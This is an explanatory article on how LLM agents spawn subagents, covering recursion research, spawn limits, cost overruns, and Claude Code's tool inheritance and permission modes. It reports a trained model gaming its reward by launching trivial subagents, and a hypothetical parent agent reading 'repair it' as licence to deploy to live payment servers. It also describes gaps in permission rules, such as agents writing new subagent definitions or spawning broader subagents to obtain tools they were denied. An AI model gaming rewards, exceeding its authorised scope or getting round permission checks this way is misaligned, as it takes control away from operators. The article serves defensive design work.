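# How LLM agents spawn subagents, and how those subagents send data and deploy code

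## What agents, tools and subagents are

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) running in a loop. The model specifies an action, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the model specifies no further actions. Programmers use agents to search code, run tests and edit files, and companies connect them to databases, email and the systems that release software. Many agents can also start other agents, called subagents, and give them part of the job. In some products, subagents can start their own subagents, so one sentence from a person can start a tree of agents.

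A model without such a loop can only write text. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes how the model lists steps and the user becomes "its hands", finding the document, creating the ticket and running the pipeline. The model doesn't receive the result of each step, so it has to guess the current state. An agent receives the results and doesn't need a person to carry out the steps.

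### The agent loop

A tool is an operation that the model may request, such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email. The agent's developer tells the model each tool's name, what it does and what arguments it takes. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and the arguments filled in. The harness, the software around the model, receives the request and acts on it.

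The builder's program usually runs the tools, though Anthropic's servers run a few, such as web search. Either way, the result goes back into the conversation as text. The model never runs anything itself, as Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*. It receives each tool's description and output, but not the code that produces the output.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces a small job through this cycle, a request to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts:

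1. The model asks to run the tests. The harness runs them and returns three failures.
2. The model asks to read the file and its tests. The harness returns their contents.
3. The model asks for an edit and then for a second test run. The harness does both, and all three tests pass.
4. The model writes a sentence saying that it has fixed the bug. This reply has no tool call in it, so the loop ends.

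If an operator had capped this agent at two rounds of tool use, it would have stopped before the edit. Larger jobs run much longer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes OpenAI's coding agent Codex, notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single message.

The model chooses the calls, but the operator decides, through the harness, which of them run. According to Anthropic, when a call is refused, the model receives a rejection message as the result and then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, the documentation of another agent framework, describes similar handling of failures, in which the harness returns an error to the model so that it can recover or try an alternative. The model may therefore still find another way to reach its goal after one command is blocked.

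### The context window

A model can only take into account what fits in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can use in one pass. Engineers measure this in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the count includes the model's own output. The prompt grows with every tool result because the harness resends the earlier conversation each time it queries the model. Willison writes in *Subagents* that the largest windows hold around 1,000,000 tokens and that benchmarks frequently report better results below 200,000. An agent that reads server logs can use up much of its window on lines it will never need again.

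When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter summary, a step known as compaction. Anthropic's *Glossary* warns that instructions given only in conversation may be lost at this point. For example, an agent told "Don't touch the live database" at the start of a long session may no longer have that instruction by the end. A rule in the harness does not depend on the model's memory.

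### Why agents hand work to subagents

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts and that has its own context window. The parent's model requests one through an ordinary tool call, and the harness sets up the new loop. According to *Create custom subagents*, Anthropic's manual for this feature of its coding agent Claude Code, a subagent usually begins with its own standing instructions, a task message that the parent's model wrote, and some background such as the project's instruction files. It does not get the parent's conversation or the files the parent has already read. When it finishes, only its final report goes back to the parent.

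The main advantage of a subagent is its fresh context. Willison gives an example from his own website, where he asked Claude Code to change how a page highlights edited text. The parent first sent a subagent to find the relevant code, with a task message that listed four things to look for, the directories to check and some keywords to try. The subagent returned file names and line numbers, so the parent could start editing without using its own context window for the search.

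Subagents also save time when parts of a job do not depend on each other, because the parent can run several at once, perhaps on a cheaper and faster model. People also give subagents specialised instructions, to act as a code reviewer, for example, or as a test runner that reads pages of output and reports only the failures. Willison cautions against splitting a job among dozens of specialists, since the parent can review or debug well itself if it has enough tokens left.

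Not everyone finds subagents necessary. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of adding them to a company's own system, reports that some other solution had always felt more natural. According to the account, subagents proved extremely useful only later, when ordinary code began passing single decisions to a model.

The same engineer also doubts the claim that subagents improve security. Anthropic lists enforcing constraints among the reasons to use them, because an operator can give a subagent fewer tools than its parent. The engineer does not think this is meaningfully more secure, though it could add some friction if one subagent fetches outside material and another handles internal data. Both positions seem partly right. A subagent without a tool for editing files cannot call one, but it reports to a parent that may well have that tool and that acts on the report.

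### One agent, one layer of subagents, or recursive spawning

From the outside, three quite different arrangements can produce the same long list of tool calls.

In the auth.ts job, one agent makes many calls. It has one context window, and one model reads every result. This is still true when the harness runs several calls at once, as Anthropic's does for read-only calls.

With one layer of subagents, a parent agent can start subagents, but they cannot start their own. Each subagent has its own context window, and the parent learns about the subagent's work from its report. The parent is the agent the user spoke to, and it writes every task message, so each instruction is one step away from the user's own words.

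In recursive spawning, subagents start their own subagents. Claude Code allows this by default, and Anthropic gives the example of a reviewer that starts a separate checker for each problem it finds. The reviewer works from a message written by the parent, and each checker works from a message written by the reviewer. In an interactive terminal session, the user gets only the top subagent's summary, which condenses its own subagents' reports.

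You can tell which arrangement a system has from the number of context windows and who wrote the task message in each, but not from the number of tool calls.

### Sandbox, credential, MCP and prompt injection

A sandbox is an enforced limit on the files, network addresses and credentials that a process can reach. It applies whatever tool calls the model makes, but only to tools that run inside it. According to Bolin, Codex's sandbox covers the command-running tool that Codex supplies, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

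A credential is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof that the caller may do something. Unless each agent has its own credential, the service cannot determine whether a request came from a person, a parent agent or a subagent three layers down.

MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems such as databases, calendars and code hosting. The MCP project compares it to a USB-C port and reports close to half a billion downloads a month for its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The specification's page on tools (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026) recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and it leaves each application to build the confirmation prompt.

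Prompt injection is text that an agent reads in a web page, file or tool result and mistakes for instructions. Following it may lead the agent to do things the user never wanted. The text can also reach a parent agent through a subagent's report, so Claude Code scans those reports for passages that imitate its own system messages. Anthropic says the scan does not determine whether a passage is malicious and cannot replace limits on what a subagent can access.

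### A request to repair a payment service

Suppose that a company's payment service has started to reject valid cards. An engineer opens an agent and types, "The payment service is failing. Find out why and repair it." The harness gives the agent tools to read logs, edit code, run commands and start subagents, and it lets each subagent start its own. Every step below uses only the mechanisms described above.

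| Agent | What the model decides | What the harness executes |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | To look at the logs first. It requests a log reader and writes the task message. | Opens a new context window with that message and starts the loop. |
| Log reader (child) | Which logs to search, and what to report: the errors began with yesterday's change to the card check. | Runs the searches and returns only the report. |
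| Parent | That the card check needs a code change. It requests a patch writer. | Starts the patch writer. |
| Patch writer (child) | Which lines to change and which tests to run. | Edits a copy of the code inside a sandbox, runs the tests, returns the report. |
| Parent | That "repair it" includes releasing the patch. It requests a release agent. | Starts the release agent. |
| Release agent (child) | To give the rollout to a subagent of its own, with the message "Deploy the tested patch to the payment servers." | Starts the rollout agent. |
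| Rollout agent (grandchild) | To call the command tool with the company's deploy command. | Checks its permission rules, runs the command with the company's deploy credential, returns the output. |

Until the last row nothing has changed for anyone outside the company's own workspace. After it, customers' payments run through new code.

The rollout agent never saw the engineer's request. Its instruction came from the release agent, which was acting on a message from the parent agent. The parent had interpreted "repair it" as permission to release. The engineer may have meant that, or may have wanted to review a patch first. The rollout agent can't tell which from its own context, and the instruction it received seems perfectly clear.

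For both the log search and the deploy command, a model wrote a structured request and the harness carried it out. The loop has no built-in distinction between a request that reads a file and one that changes a live service, so someone has to add one to the harness through permission rules, sandboxes and separate credentials.

### Delegating work and delegating the right to act

A task message assigns work to an agent but doesn't give it permission to act on the outside world. That permission comes from the tools the harness offers the agent, the credentials those tools use, and the rules that decide which calls run without asking a person. An agent can receive a task without that permission, or the permission without a task.

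Anthropic says that when a subagent returns a report as its result, Claude Code puts it under a header stating that any instructions or claims of approval inside are the subagent's words and carry no authority from the user. The parent's messages to a subagent need the same caution, because the subagent's tools and credentials determine what it can do. If the parent tells the release agent that it may deploy, but the harness gives that agent no deploy tool and no other access to the credential, the agent can only report that it is stuck. The log reader, asked only to search the logs, can release software to the payment servers if it has also received the parent's command tool and the deploy credential.

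## How an agent spawns further agents

The parent agent in the payment example starts its subagents one at a time, with a separate tool call for each. An agent that can run code can instead write a short program that starts hundreds of subagents, then run it with a single tool call. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that offers both methods.

### A structured call that starts one subagent

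With a structured call, the parent's model writes one task message, and the harness runs one subagent on it and returns the subagent's final report as the call's result.

In Lumer and colleagues' system, a subagent receives the item it must handle, relevant excerpts and the format for its answer. It can read and write files, run commands, search the web and start subagents of its own, but it can't exchange messages with the other subagents.

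The parent doesn't always have to wait for the subagent to finish. *ReDel* (Zhu, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2024), an open-source toolkit, offers two versions of the call. One makes the parent wait for the result, and the other lets it continue and collect the result later with a separate call. If the parent never collects the result, nobody reads what the subagent produced. Zhu and colleagues call such subagents zombies and found them fairly rare, but one with a deployment tool could still have deployed code.

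Structured calls become impractical for large jobs. The model has to write every task message itself, and the provider's interface limits how many tool calls the model can make in one turn. Lumer and colleagues' parent agent therefore uses structured calls only for one to five items.

### A script that starts many subagents

Lumer and colleagues give the example of a document with 1,772 labelled entries, spread over 536,000 tokens, in which a model has to judge every entry. The work then goes as follows:

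1. The parent inspects the document and decides how to divide it.
2. It writes a Python program with a loop that creates one task per entry and fills in the task message from the entry's text.
3. It runs the program through its command tool.
4. The program starts the subagents in parallel and waits until all of them have finished.
5. Each subagent writes its answer to an output file, and the program combines the answers and prints the result.
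6. The harness returns the printed text to the parent.

The parent never sees the subagents' reasoning, tool calls or intermediate files. It hasn't read most of the task messages either, because it wrote only a template, which the loop filled in with each entry. A mistake in the template reaches every subagent. If someone has planted an instruction in one of the entries, the loop copies it into a subagent's task message.

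The script also avoids the cap on calls per turn. The provider counts only the one tool call that runs the script, however many subagents the script starts. An operator who wants to limit the number of subagents has to count them in the function that starts each one, because the parent's list of tool calls doesn't show them.

With both mechanisms, the parent's model decides whether to spawn. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain et al., 2026) leaves that decision to the harness. Before any agent starts, the harness scores the request from 0 to 10 on features such as its length, the number of separate requirements and the presence of words like "analyze" or "design". If the score is above a threshold, the harness splits the task among several agents. This makes spawning more predictable, but the score depends on the wording. For example, "The payment service is failing. Find out why and repair it"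 would get the lowest score for length, even if the repair turned out to be large.

### Earlier systems

*THREAD* (Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) spawned subagents without a tool call. The model wrote a special marker in its text, and the surrounding program paused it and started a copy, giving the copy the last line the model had written. When the copy finished, the program pasted its printed output into the parent's text and the parent continued. Every copy also received the same worked examples, which showed when to spawn. The model used the same marker to take actions in the outside environment.

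With this method, GPT-4 completed 98.5% of 134 test games in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The best earlier method that kept no memory of past games completed 91.0%.

Zhu and colleagues' ReDel, from the same year, used ordinary tool calls and no worked examples. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, it completed 20.3% of tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 16.2% for a single agent. Two failures were common in the logs. Some agents took on too large a task alone and filled their context windows. Others did no work and passed the same task to a new child, on the mistaken assumption that the child would have tools they lacked. The child often did the same, and the chain continued until it hit the depth limit or ran out of time.

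Such chains appeared in 44.8% of GPT-4o's WebArena runs and 17.7% of the weaker GPT-3.5's, by a rough count based on the shape of each tree. These models are old, so the rates may not apply to newer ones, but a harness still needs a way to end such a chain.

The script mechanism also has a precedent in *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), which describes code sessions where a model can open a child session for a subtask, pass it arguments and receive a value back.

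### Recursion over model calls and over full agents

A recursive system can also call a bare model instead of an agent. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the user's prompt as a variable in a Python session, outside the model's context window. The first model, called the root, receives only basic facts about the prompt, such as its length and how it begins. It writes code that cuts the prompt into pieces and calls a model on each piece. The root then receives a shortened version of whatever the code prints, which keeps the long text out of its context window.

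With one layer of recursion, these calls go to plain models, which take in text and return text, but with more layers they go to models that have their own Python sessions.

Unlike a plain model call, a full agent can directly cause an external effect (a change outside the sandbox), for example by calling a tool that emails a customer. Lumer and colleagues make the same distinction between recursion with and without tools, but they overstate it when they write that a recursive language model cannot run code. Zhang and colleagues' root model writes Python, which the session runs. If nothing isolates the session from the network, that code could also send data out.

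Recursion helps more on some tasks than on others. One of Zhang and colleagues' tests has 20 questions whose answers depend on nearly every pair of entries in a document. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 43.9 with the Python session but no calls to other models, 58.0 with one layer of calls, 65.5 with two and 76.0 with three. More than half of the gain therefore came from the session. On Oolong, a benchmark where the work grows only in proportion to the document's length, the scores with one, two and three layers were 56.0, 56.5 and 58.0.

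Qwen3-Coder, a weaker coding model, scored 48.0 on Oolong with one layer but only 26.0 with two. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to syntax errors that spread through the nested sessions.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the work with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Adding a second layer of recursion did not improve any score. On a simple search task, DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds without recursion, 89.3 seconds with one layer and 344.5 seconds with two. Wang ran only 20 questions per condition, once each. DeepSeek's score on Oolong rose from 0% without recursion to 42.1% with one layer, but this may overstate the gain, because Wang's debugging notes trace a 0% run to correct answers in the wrong format.

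*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that recursion with a fixed number of layers can solve no more problems than a single model that summarises its context as it goes. Recursion adds power only when the depth can grow with the problem. The theorem concerns what is possible in principle, so a few layers may still make a real model more accurate.

### The test of recursive agents

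Lumer and colleagues tested their system on Oolong-Synthetic, a version of the same benchmark. They used 199 questions spread over 13 document lengths, from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. The parent and every subagent ran on GPT-5.

| System, all with GPT-5 | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | 59.22% |
| Recursive language model | 64.38% |
| Single coding agent (Codex) | 71.75% |
| Recursive agents | 81.36% |

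The 95% confidence interval for the recursive agents' score is 76.0% to 86.5%. They scored 9.61 points higher than the coding agent (4.2 to 14.8) and 16.98 points higher than the recursive language model (11.5 to 22.0). With Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of GPT-5, the system scored 89.77%.

Those intervals are too narrow because Lumer and colleagues treated the three lower scores as exact. They took those scores from an earlier paper by Cao and colleagues and had no results for individual questions. They also write that the gains hold at every document length, but their recursive agents with GPT-5 scored below the coding agent's overall average of 71.75% at four of the 13 lengths, including 4 million tokens. Each length has only 14 to 16 questions, so this doesn't show that the coding agent was better at those lengths.

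Lumer and colleagues attribute the improvement to the harness, since the model stayed the same. That seems reasonable, but they didn't show that recursion was responsible, because they didn't vary its depth. One layer of subagents might have done as well. They also didn't measure tokens or running time for GPT-5. Each subagent rereads shared material, which they name as the main recurring overhead, so the recursive system may have used far more computation than the coding agent it beat. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether the improvement was worth the extra money.

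### Training a model to delegate

The systems so far rely on a model that nobody trained specifically to manage subagents. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, train one model to fill every position in the tree. It can call a function named launch_subagent from Python, either one call after another or several at once. Training then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm makes the behaviour behind higher rewards more likely. Each agent in the tree gets its own reward:

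reward = own success + λ × (average success of its direct children)

An agent's success is scored from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much the success of its children counts. If λ is 0.4, an agent that succeeds along with three of its four children receives 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. A program can check each subtask exactly in the crafting game described below, while another model judges the subtasks on the other two benchmarks. The lower layers usually contain more agents than the upper ones, so the algorithm gives each layer the same total weight.

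Gandhi and colleagues also tried rewarding the number of successful subagents. Under that rule, 20 trivial successes would add 8 points to the reward, whereas averaging over the subagents adds at most 0.4. The model learned to start many subagents on easy, unnecessary tasks, and its success rate collapsed after step 40 of training. In two of the three main experiments, they set λ to 0 because the model already delegated enough.

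The main comparison is with a single agent trained on the same tasks. The times cover only tasks where both succeeded or, for Oolong-Real, where both scored above zero.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Recursive agents | Average time, single and recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting game, all tasks | 73% | 96% | 35.7 s and 19.8 s |
| Crafting game, hard tasks | 20% | 88% | 180.0 s and 73.3 s |
| Oolong-Real, long transcripts | 0.203 | 0.320 | 12.6 s and 175.4 s |
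| DeepDive, web research | 24% | 40% | 13.3 s and 233.0 s |

Recursion saved time in the crafting game because many items don't depend on each other, and 83.9% of the spawning calls ran at the same time as others. In DeepDive, each search depends on the last, so only 1.6% of the calls overlapped, and the recursive agents took about 18 times as long. The DeepDive result is based on only 50 questions.

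The Oolong-Real comparison favours recursion because the 32,000-token limit during training was too small for the transcripts, so the single agent learned to search them for patterns instead of reading them. Almost all the successful trees there had one layer of subagents, though the harness allowed two. The crafting game, where making one item can require making several others first, produced much deeper trees. Deep recursion seems to help when the task has many nested parts.

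### How fast the tree grows

Spawn depth is the number of layers of subagents below the first agent. If every agent starts b children and the spawn depth is d, the total number of agents, including the first, is

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1), for b greater than 1.

| Children per agent | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 156 |
| 10 | 11 | 111 | 1,111 |
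| 20 | 21 | 421 | 8,421 |

If every agent above the bottom layer starts five children, a tree of depth 3 has 156 agents, 125 of them in the bottom layer. The first agent reads five reports, each summarizing the work of 31 agents. Most trees are smaller because many agents finish their tasks without starting any children. If each agent only passes the task on to one child, a tree of depth 3 has four agents.

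The model also chooses how many subagents to spawn, sometimes badly. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder made thousands of model calls for basic tasks until they added a warning to its instructions.

Designers don't all count depth the same way. *AgentSpawn* (2026), a proposal for code-writing agents, recommends a limit of three levels, counting the parent as one. With five children per agent, that allows 31 agents, while three layers of subagents below the parent would allow 156. Anyone setting a depth limit should check whether the software counts the parent.

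### Limits on depth, concurrency and total number

A depth limit stops chains of delegation. It ended the loops in ReDel, where agent after agent passed on the same task. But it doesn't limit how many children an agent can start. Lumer and colleagues give an example with one subagent for each of 1,772 entries. This needs only one layer, and their default limit is three.

When an agent reaches the limit on spawning further agents, Zhang and colleagues' system turns a request for another recursive model into a plain model call, so the work continues in a simpler form. Claude Code instead removes the tool for starting subagents, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

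A concurrency limit restricts how many subagents run at once. It reduces server load and slows a runaway tree of subagents, which gives a person more time to notice. It doesn't restrict the total, because each subagent that finishes makes room for another. With 20 places, 1,772 subagents could run in 89 batches. Some harnesses also exempt certain subagents from the limit. Claude Code, for example, exempts those that resume earlier work. If a harness makes new subagents queue, it should free the places of parents that are only waiting. Otherwise, waiting parents can occupy every place and prevent their children from starting.

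A total limit counts every agent that the tree has started, including those that have finished, so it directly bounds the figures in the table. The harness must keep one count for the whole tree, since five children with separate counts could each use the full allowance. A total limit doesn't stop a single agent from making tool calls for hours, so Gandhi and colleagues also limit the steps each agent may take, and *AgentSpawn* proposes a timeout of 30 minutes per child.

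None of these limits depends on what the agents do, so a tree of two agents can release software while a tree of 1,773 may do nothing more than read a document.

### Runaway cost

Operators often notice a runaway tree of agents only when they see the bill. *AgentSpawn* reports an average of 87,000 tokens per task with a single agent and 134,000 with spawning, which is 54% more when the system works as intended. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 incidents in which agents overran their expected cost, taken from public issue reports in 21 software projects. In the most expensive, a user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending. Another user lost $235 in four days because Claude Code kept compacting the conversation in a loop.

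Khan searched for projects and reports that mentioned cost problems, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur but not how common they are. It also suggests that subagents aren't the main cause. Khan attributes 27 of 110 entries to retry loops and 11 to delegation. The 110 entries include feature requests and known gaps as well as the 63 incidents. A second rater agreed only moderately with Khan's grouping by cause, so the exact counts are uncertain.

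Limits on turns or recursion don't cap spending, because one call can cost far more than another. In Khan's tests, such limits let spending reach nearly 14 times a cap of about half a cent. Tools that check the cost after each call did better but still allowed one call too many. To stay under a cap, the harness has to reserve the highest likely cost of each call before making it, and refuse the call if too little money remains.

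Subagents that share a budget can overspend it. Suppose one dollar remains and two subagents check the balance at the same moment. Each finds enough for an 80-cent call, and together they spend $1.60. Khan reproduced this race condition in a Python program, which exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. A version that let only one subagent check and spend at a time never exceeded it. Khan's software library avoids the race by splitting the parent agent's budget into separate amounts for the subagents, and a program that uses the library won't compile if its code lets a parent reuse money already given to a subagent.

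Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost, so it can refuse work the budget would have covered. The guarantee also fails for reasoning models, whose providers charge for hidden tokens that the output limit doesn't cover. For these models, Khan recommends relying first on the provider's own controls.

### A larger tree for the payment repair

The payment repair has used five agents so far: the parent, its three children and the rollout agent. Suppose the log reader finds 400 log files and writes a script that starts a subagent for each one. The tree now has 405 agents, but its depth is still two, because the rollout agent was already in the second layer. A depth limit of three allows this, and a concurrency limit of 20 only restricts how many agents run at once, not the total. The parent still receives one report about yesterday's change to the card check.

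A total limit of 50 agents would stop the script partway, but the log reader would have used the whole allowance before the parent could start the patch writer, and the repair would stall. The parent could instead give each child its own share, such as 30 agents for the log search and five each for the patch and the release. The release agent needs only one of its five to deploy the patch.

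## Which tools and permissions a subagent receives

Tool inheritance is the rule by which a subagent receives some or all of its parent's tools and permissions, and it differs between products and sometimes between versions of the same product. Depending on a few lines of configuration, just one of the 405 agents in the payment repair might be able to deploy the patch, or all of them might, so an operator can't tell from the size of a tree which agents in it can release software.

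To list what an agent can use, an operator has to check its tools, credentials and approval rules, and the other agents it can start. Those other agents are easy to forget, but an agent that can't deploy anything itself may be able to start one that can.

Anthropic documents these rules for Claude Code in enough detail to work through them. The description below covers the product as of November 2026.

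### How Claude Code works out a subagent's tools

Each kind of subagent has a short definition file. The file must contain a name and a description, which the parent's model reads when it decides whether to delegate. The other fields are optional, including one called tools. If the author leaves that field out, the subagent inherits every tool that subagents may have. According to Anthropic, the harness arrives at the final set as follows:

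1. It takes the tools of the main conversation, both the built-in ones and those from MCP servers.
2. It removes a few tools that no ordinary subagent may have, even if the definition lists them. Among them are the tool for asking the user a question and, at the depth limit, the Agent tool, which starts subagents.
3. If the subagent runs in the background, as it does by default, the harness removes all but about 20 of the other built-in tools. Every MCP tool stays.
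4. It removes any tool that the definition lists under disallowedTools.
5. If the definition has a tools field, it keeps only the tools on that list.

The background filter leaves the subagent with the tools that matter most for safety, including those for running shell commands, editing files and fetching web pages. If the session is connected to the company's email through MCP, the subagent can also send email. Because of the filter, the same subagent definition can produce different tools in the foreground and the background. Claude Code reports an error only if the subagent would have no tools left.

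### Settings that add tools

An operator who reads only the tools field can miss several additions.

A subagent's definition can connect it to an MCP server that its parent lacks. Claude Code opens the connection when the subagent starts and closes it when the subagent finishes. Anthropic suggests this to save context, because the server's tool descriptions stay out of the main conversation. But a list of the parent's tools then doesn't cover everything the tree of agents can reach. If the definition belongs to a project, Claude Code connects such a server only after the user has marked the folder as trusted. Versions before 2.1.238 didn't check this. A plugin's subagent definition can't add servers this way, and a company's administrators can block servers for every subagent.

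Another optional field gives a subagent a memory folder that lasts between conversations. Turning on memory also enables the tools for reading, writing and editing files, which the subagent needs to keep its notes. A reviewer subagent whose definition lists only reading tools can therefore gain the ability to write files.

A fork is a subagent that starts with a copy of its parent's whole conversation. It skips both of Claude Code's filters and receives exactly the parent's tools. The model can start a fork on its own unless the operator turns the feature off or adds a rule against it.

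A subagent's name doesn't reliably indicate which tools it has. Claude Code comes with a subagent called Explore that can't use the Write or Edit tools, but a project can define its own Explore with different tools, and Claude Code will use that one instead.

Subagent definitions are ordinary files, and in Anthropic's tutorial the user asks Claude to write one. A running session loads a new or edited definition within a few seconds. So an agent that can write files could define a subagent with tools that its own definition withholds, provided the session's permission rules let it write to the definitions folder. An organisation can distribute definitions centrally to override project and personal files of the same name, but this doesn't prevent someone from adding a file with a new name.

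### Allowlists and denylists

The tools field is an allowlist, which Anthropic uses in one example to limit a researcher subagent to Read, Grep, Glob and Bash. The disallowedTools field is a denylist, which Anthropic uses in another example to let a subagent inherit every tool except Write and Edit.

If someone connects a new MCP server for issuing refunds to the session, the researcher doesn't get the refund tools because they aren't on its list, but the other subagent gets them immediately. Adding `mcp__*` to the denylist prevents this by withholding all MCP tools, but the denylist's author has to think of adding it beforehand.

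Both of Anthropic's example subagents keep Bash, the tool that runs shell commands. So does a code reviewer that Anthropic calls read-only because it lacks the Edit and Write tools. Shell commands can also overwrite files, so the reviewer can still change them unless a permission rule or a sandbox prevents it.

These two fields also cannot allow some shell commands and forbid others. Adding `Bash(git push *)` to `disallowedTools` to stop a subagent from uploading code removes the whole Bash tool. The same entry in the session's deny rules blocks only the matching commands, but for every agent, including the main one. To allow a command in one subagent and block it in another, the author can attach a hook, a small program that the harness runs before a tool call, to the subagent's definition.

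One of Anthropic's hooks searches each command from a database agent for forbidden SQL words, to keep the agent from changing data. Anthropic publishes two versions of the script. One searches for seven words, and the other also searches for REPLACE and MERGE. A REPLACE INTO command can overwrite rows without using any of the seven words, so it would pass the shorter version. Denylists usually have this weakness because the author has to think of everything harmful in advance.

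Spelling mistakes can also undo a restriction. Claude Code ignores a field name it doesn't recognise and shows no error in the session. If an author types "disallowedtools" in lower case, the subagent loads and inherits the tools the author meant to block. A mistake inside the tools list is safer, because Claude Code usually refuses to start the subagent if no entry on the list matches a real tool. Since version 2.1.296, Claude Code lists unrecognised fields in the debug log, so the log is worth reading after each change.

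### Subagents that start broader subagents

Restricting a subagent's tools doesn't necessarily restrict the subagents it starts. Anthropic describes subagents as getting their tools from the main conversation, not from the subagent that started them. For example, a reviewer with only the Read and Agent tools could start the built-in general-purpose subagent, which has every tool available to subagents, and ask it to edit a file. Anthropic advises withholding the Agent tool from a reviewer that should stay read-only, which suggests that the reviewer's limits don't apply to subagents it starts.

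The wording isn't entirely consistent. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the guide for developers building their own programs on Claude Code, says that a subagent inherits its tools from the parent, which could mean the immediate parent. Until someone has tested the version in use, an operator should assume that a subagent can have more tools than its immediate parent.

An operator can limit which kinds of subagent the main agent starts. For example, a main agent with `Agent(worker, researcher)` in its tools list can start only those two kinds. But Claude Code ignores the names in parentheses in a subagent's definition, so any subagent with the Agent tool can start any kind the session permits. To forbid a kind altogether, the operator has to add a deny rule for the whole session.

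### Which calls run without asking a person

The permission mode determines which tool calls run without a person's approval. A subagent's definition can specify a mode, but the main conversation's mode determines whether Claude Code uses it.

| Mode of the main conversation | Effect of that mode | Mode of the subagent |
|---|---|---|
| default | Asks before calls that need permission | The one in its definition, with two exceptions |
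| dontAsk | Refuses calls that would need a prompt | The one in its definition, with two exceptions |
| plan | Limits the agent to reading and planning | plan |
| acceptEdits | Accepts file edits and common file commands in the working folders | acceptEdits |
| auto | Lets a classifier review calls in place of a person | auto |
| bypassPermissions | Skips prompts, except for a few actions | bypassPermissions |

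A subagent uses the permission mode its definition specifies, or the main conversation's mode if the definition specifies none. It also uses the main conversation's mode if the definition specifies `bypassPermissions`, or `auto` where `auto` isn't available. Before version 2.1.267, a definition that specified `bypassPermissions` could let a subagent skip prompts that its parent still had.

The permission mode in a definition can therefore make a subagent more permissive than a strict parent. When the main conversation is in default mode, a subagent set to acceptEdits can change files without asking, though the parent would have to ask. The mode can't make a subagent stricter than a permissive parent. If the user has switched the session to acceptEdits, a reviewer set to plan runs in acceptEdits instead. The reviewer's tools list is a more reliable way to keep it read-only, because the list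 applies in every mode.

When a background subagent needs permission, the prompt appears in the main session with the subagent's name on it. Pressing Escape refuses that one call and lets the subagent continue. If the user approves the call for the rest of the session, the approval also covers the main conversation and other subagents, though the name on the prompt can suggest that it covers only that subagent. For example, if an engineer gives the release agent lasting permission to upload code, every agent in the session that has the shell tool receives the same permission.

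Agents can't approve tool calls for each other. A subagent treats messages from the agent that started it as directions, but those messages don't count as the user's answer to a permission prompt and can't change the subagent's permission settings.

Unattended sessions have nobody to answer prompts. Anthropic's changelog (2026) lists a setting, dated 6 November, that refuses any call that would otherwise wait for a person and lets the agent carry on with other work. It applies to subagents as well as the main session. According to the same changelog, tool calls made by mods (installed extensions) have not raised a prompt since 9 November, even where the user has a rule requiring one. Deny rules still stop these calls, which is a reason to prefer deny rules to rules that ask.

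The SDK has two similar-looking lists of tools. The allowed_tools list approves calls in advance for the whole run, while the tools field in each subagent's definition limits which tools that subagent has. In Anthropic's example, allowed_tools contains Read, Grep, Glob and Agent, but a subagent that runs tests also has shell access through Bash, so allowed_tools is not a complete list of the tools available during a run.

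### Depth and number limits in Claude Code

Until June 2026, a Claude Code subagent couldn't start another subagent. Anthropic announced in its 10 June release note, *v2.1.172*, that this version lets subagents start their own, up to five levels deep, and repeated the announcement in its digest for that week. Claude Fast's blog post *Claude Code Nested Subagents* dates the change to 9 June and reports that the official documentation still stated the old rule in three places.

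The new default lasted about six weeks. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026), version 2.1.217 turned nesting off by default again and introduced the limit of 20 subagents running at once. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026) dates that release to 21 July. By November nesting was on again, with a default of three layers below the main conversation.

A company that installed each update and kept the default settings would have seen its maximum subagent depth go from one layer to five, back to one, and then to three within six months. This would have changed which trees of subagents were possible, even though the company's subagent definitions stayed the same. Anyone who depends on a particular depth is safer setting it explicitly with the variable CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_SUBAGENT_SPAWN_DEPTH and checking it after each update.

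When 20 subagents are running, Claude Code rejects a request for another and returns an error with an instruction not to retry. Requests succeed again once fewer than 20 are running. Claude Code doesn't enforce this limit in sessions with a setting called ultracode, and agents that belong to workflows or agent teams have separate limits. There is no limit on how many subagents a session can start in total.

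### Codex and OpenClaw

OpenAI's Codex has stricter defaults. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, the Codex manual as of May 2026, subagents inherit the user's sandbox policy. They also inherit the session's MCP servers unless their definition lists others. By default, they can't start their own subagents, and up to six agent threads can be open at once. OpenAI advises leaving the nesting depth at one because, with deeper nesting, a broad instruction to delegate can cause repeated rounds of spawning.

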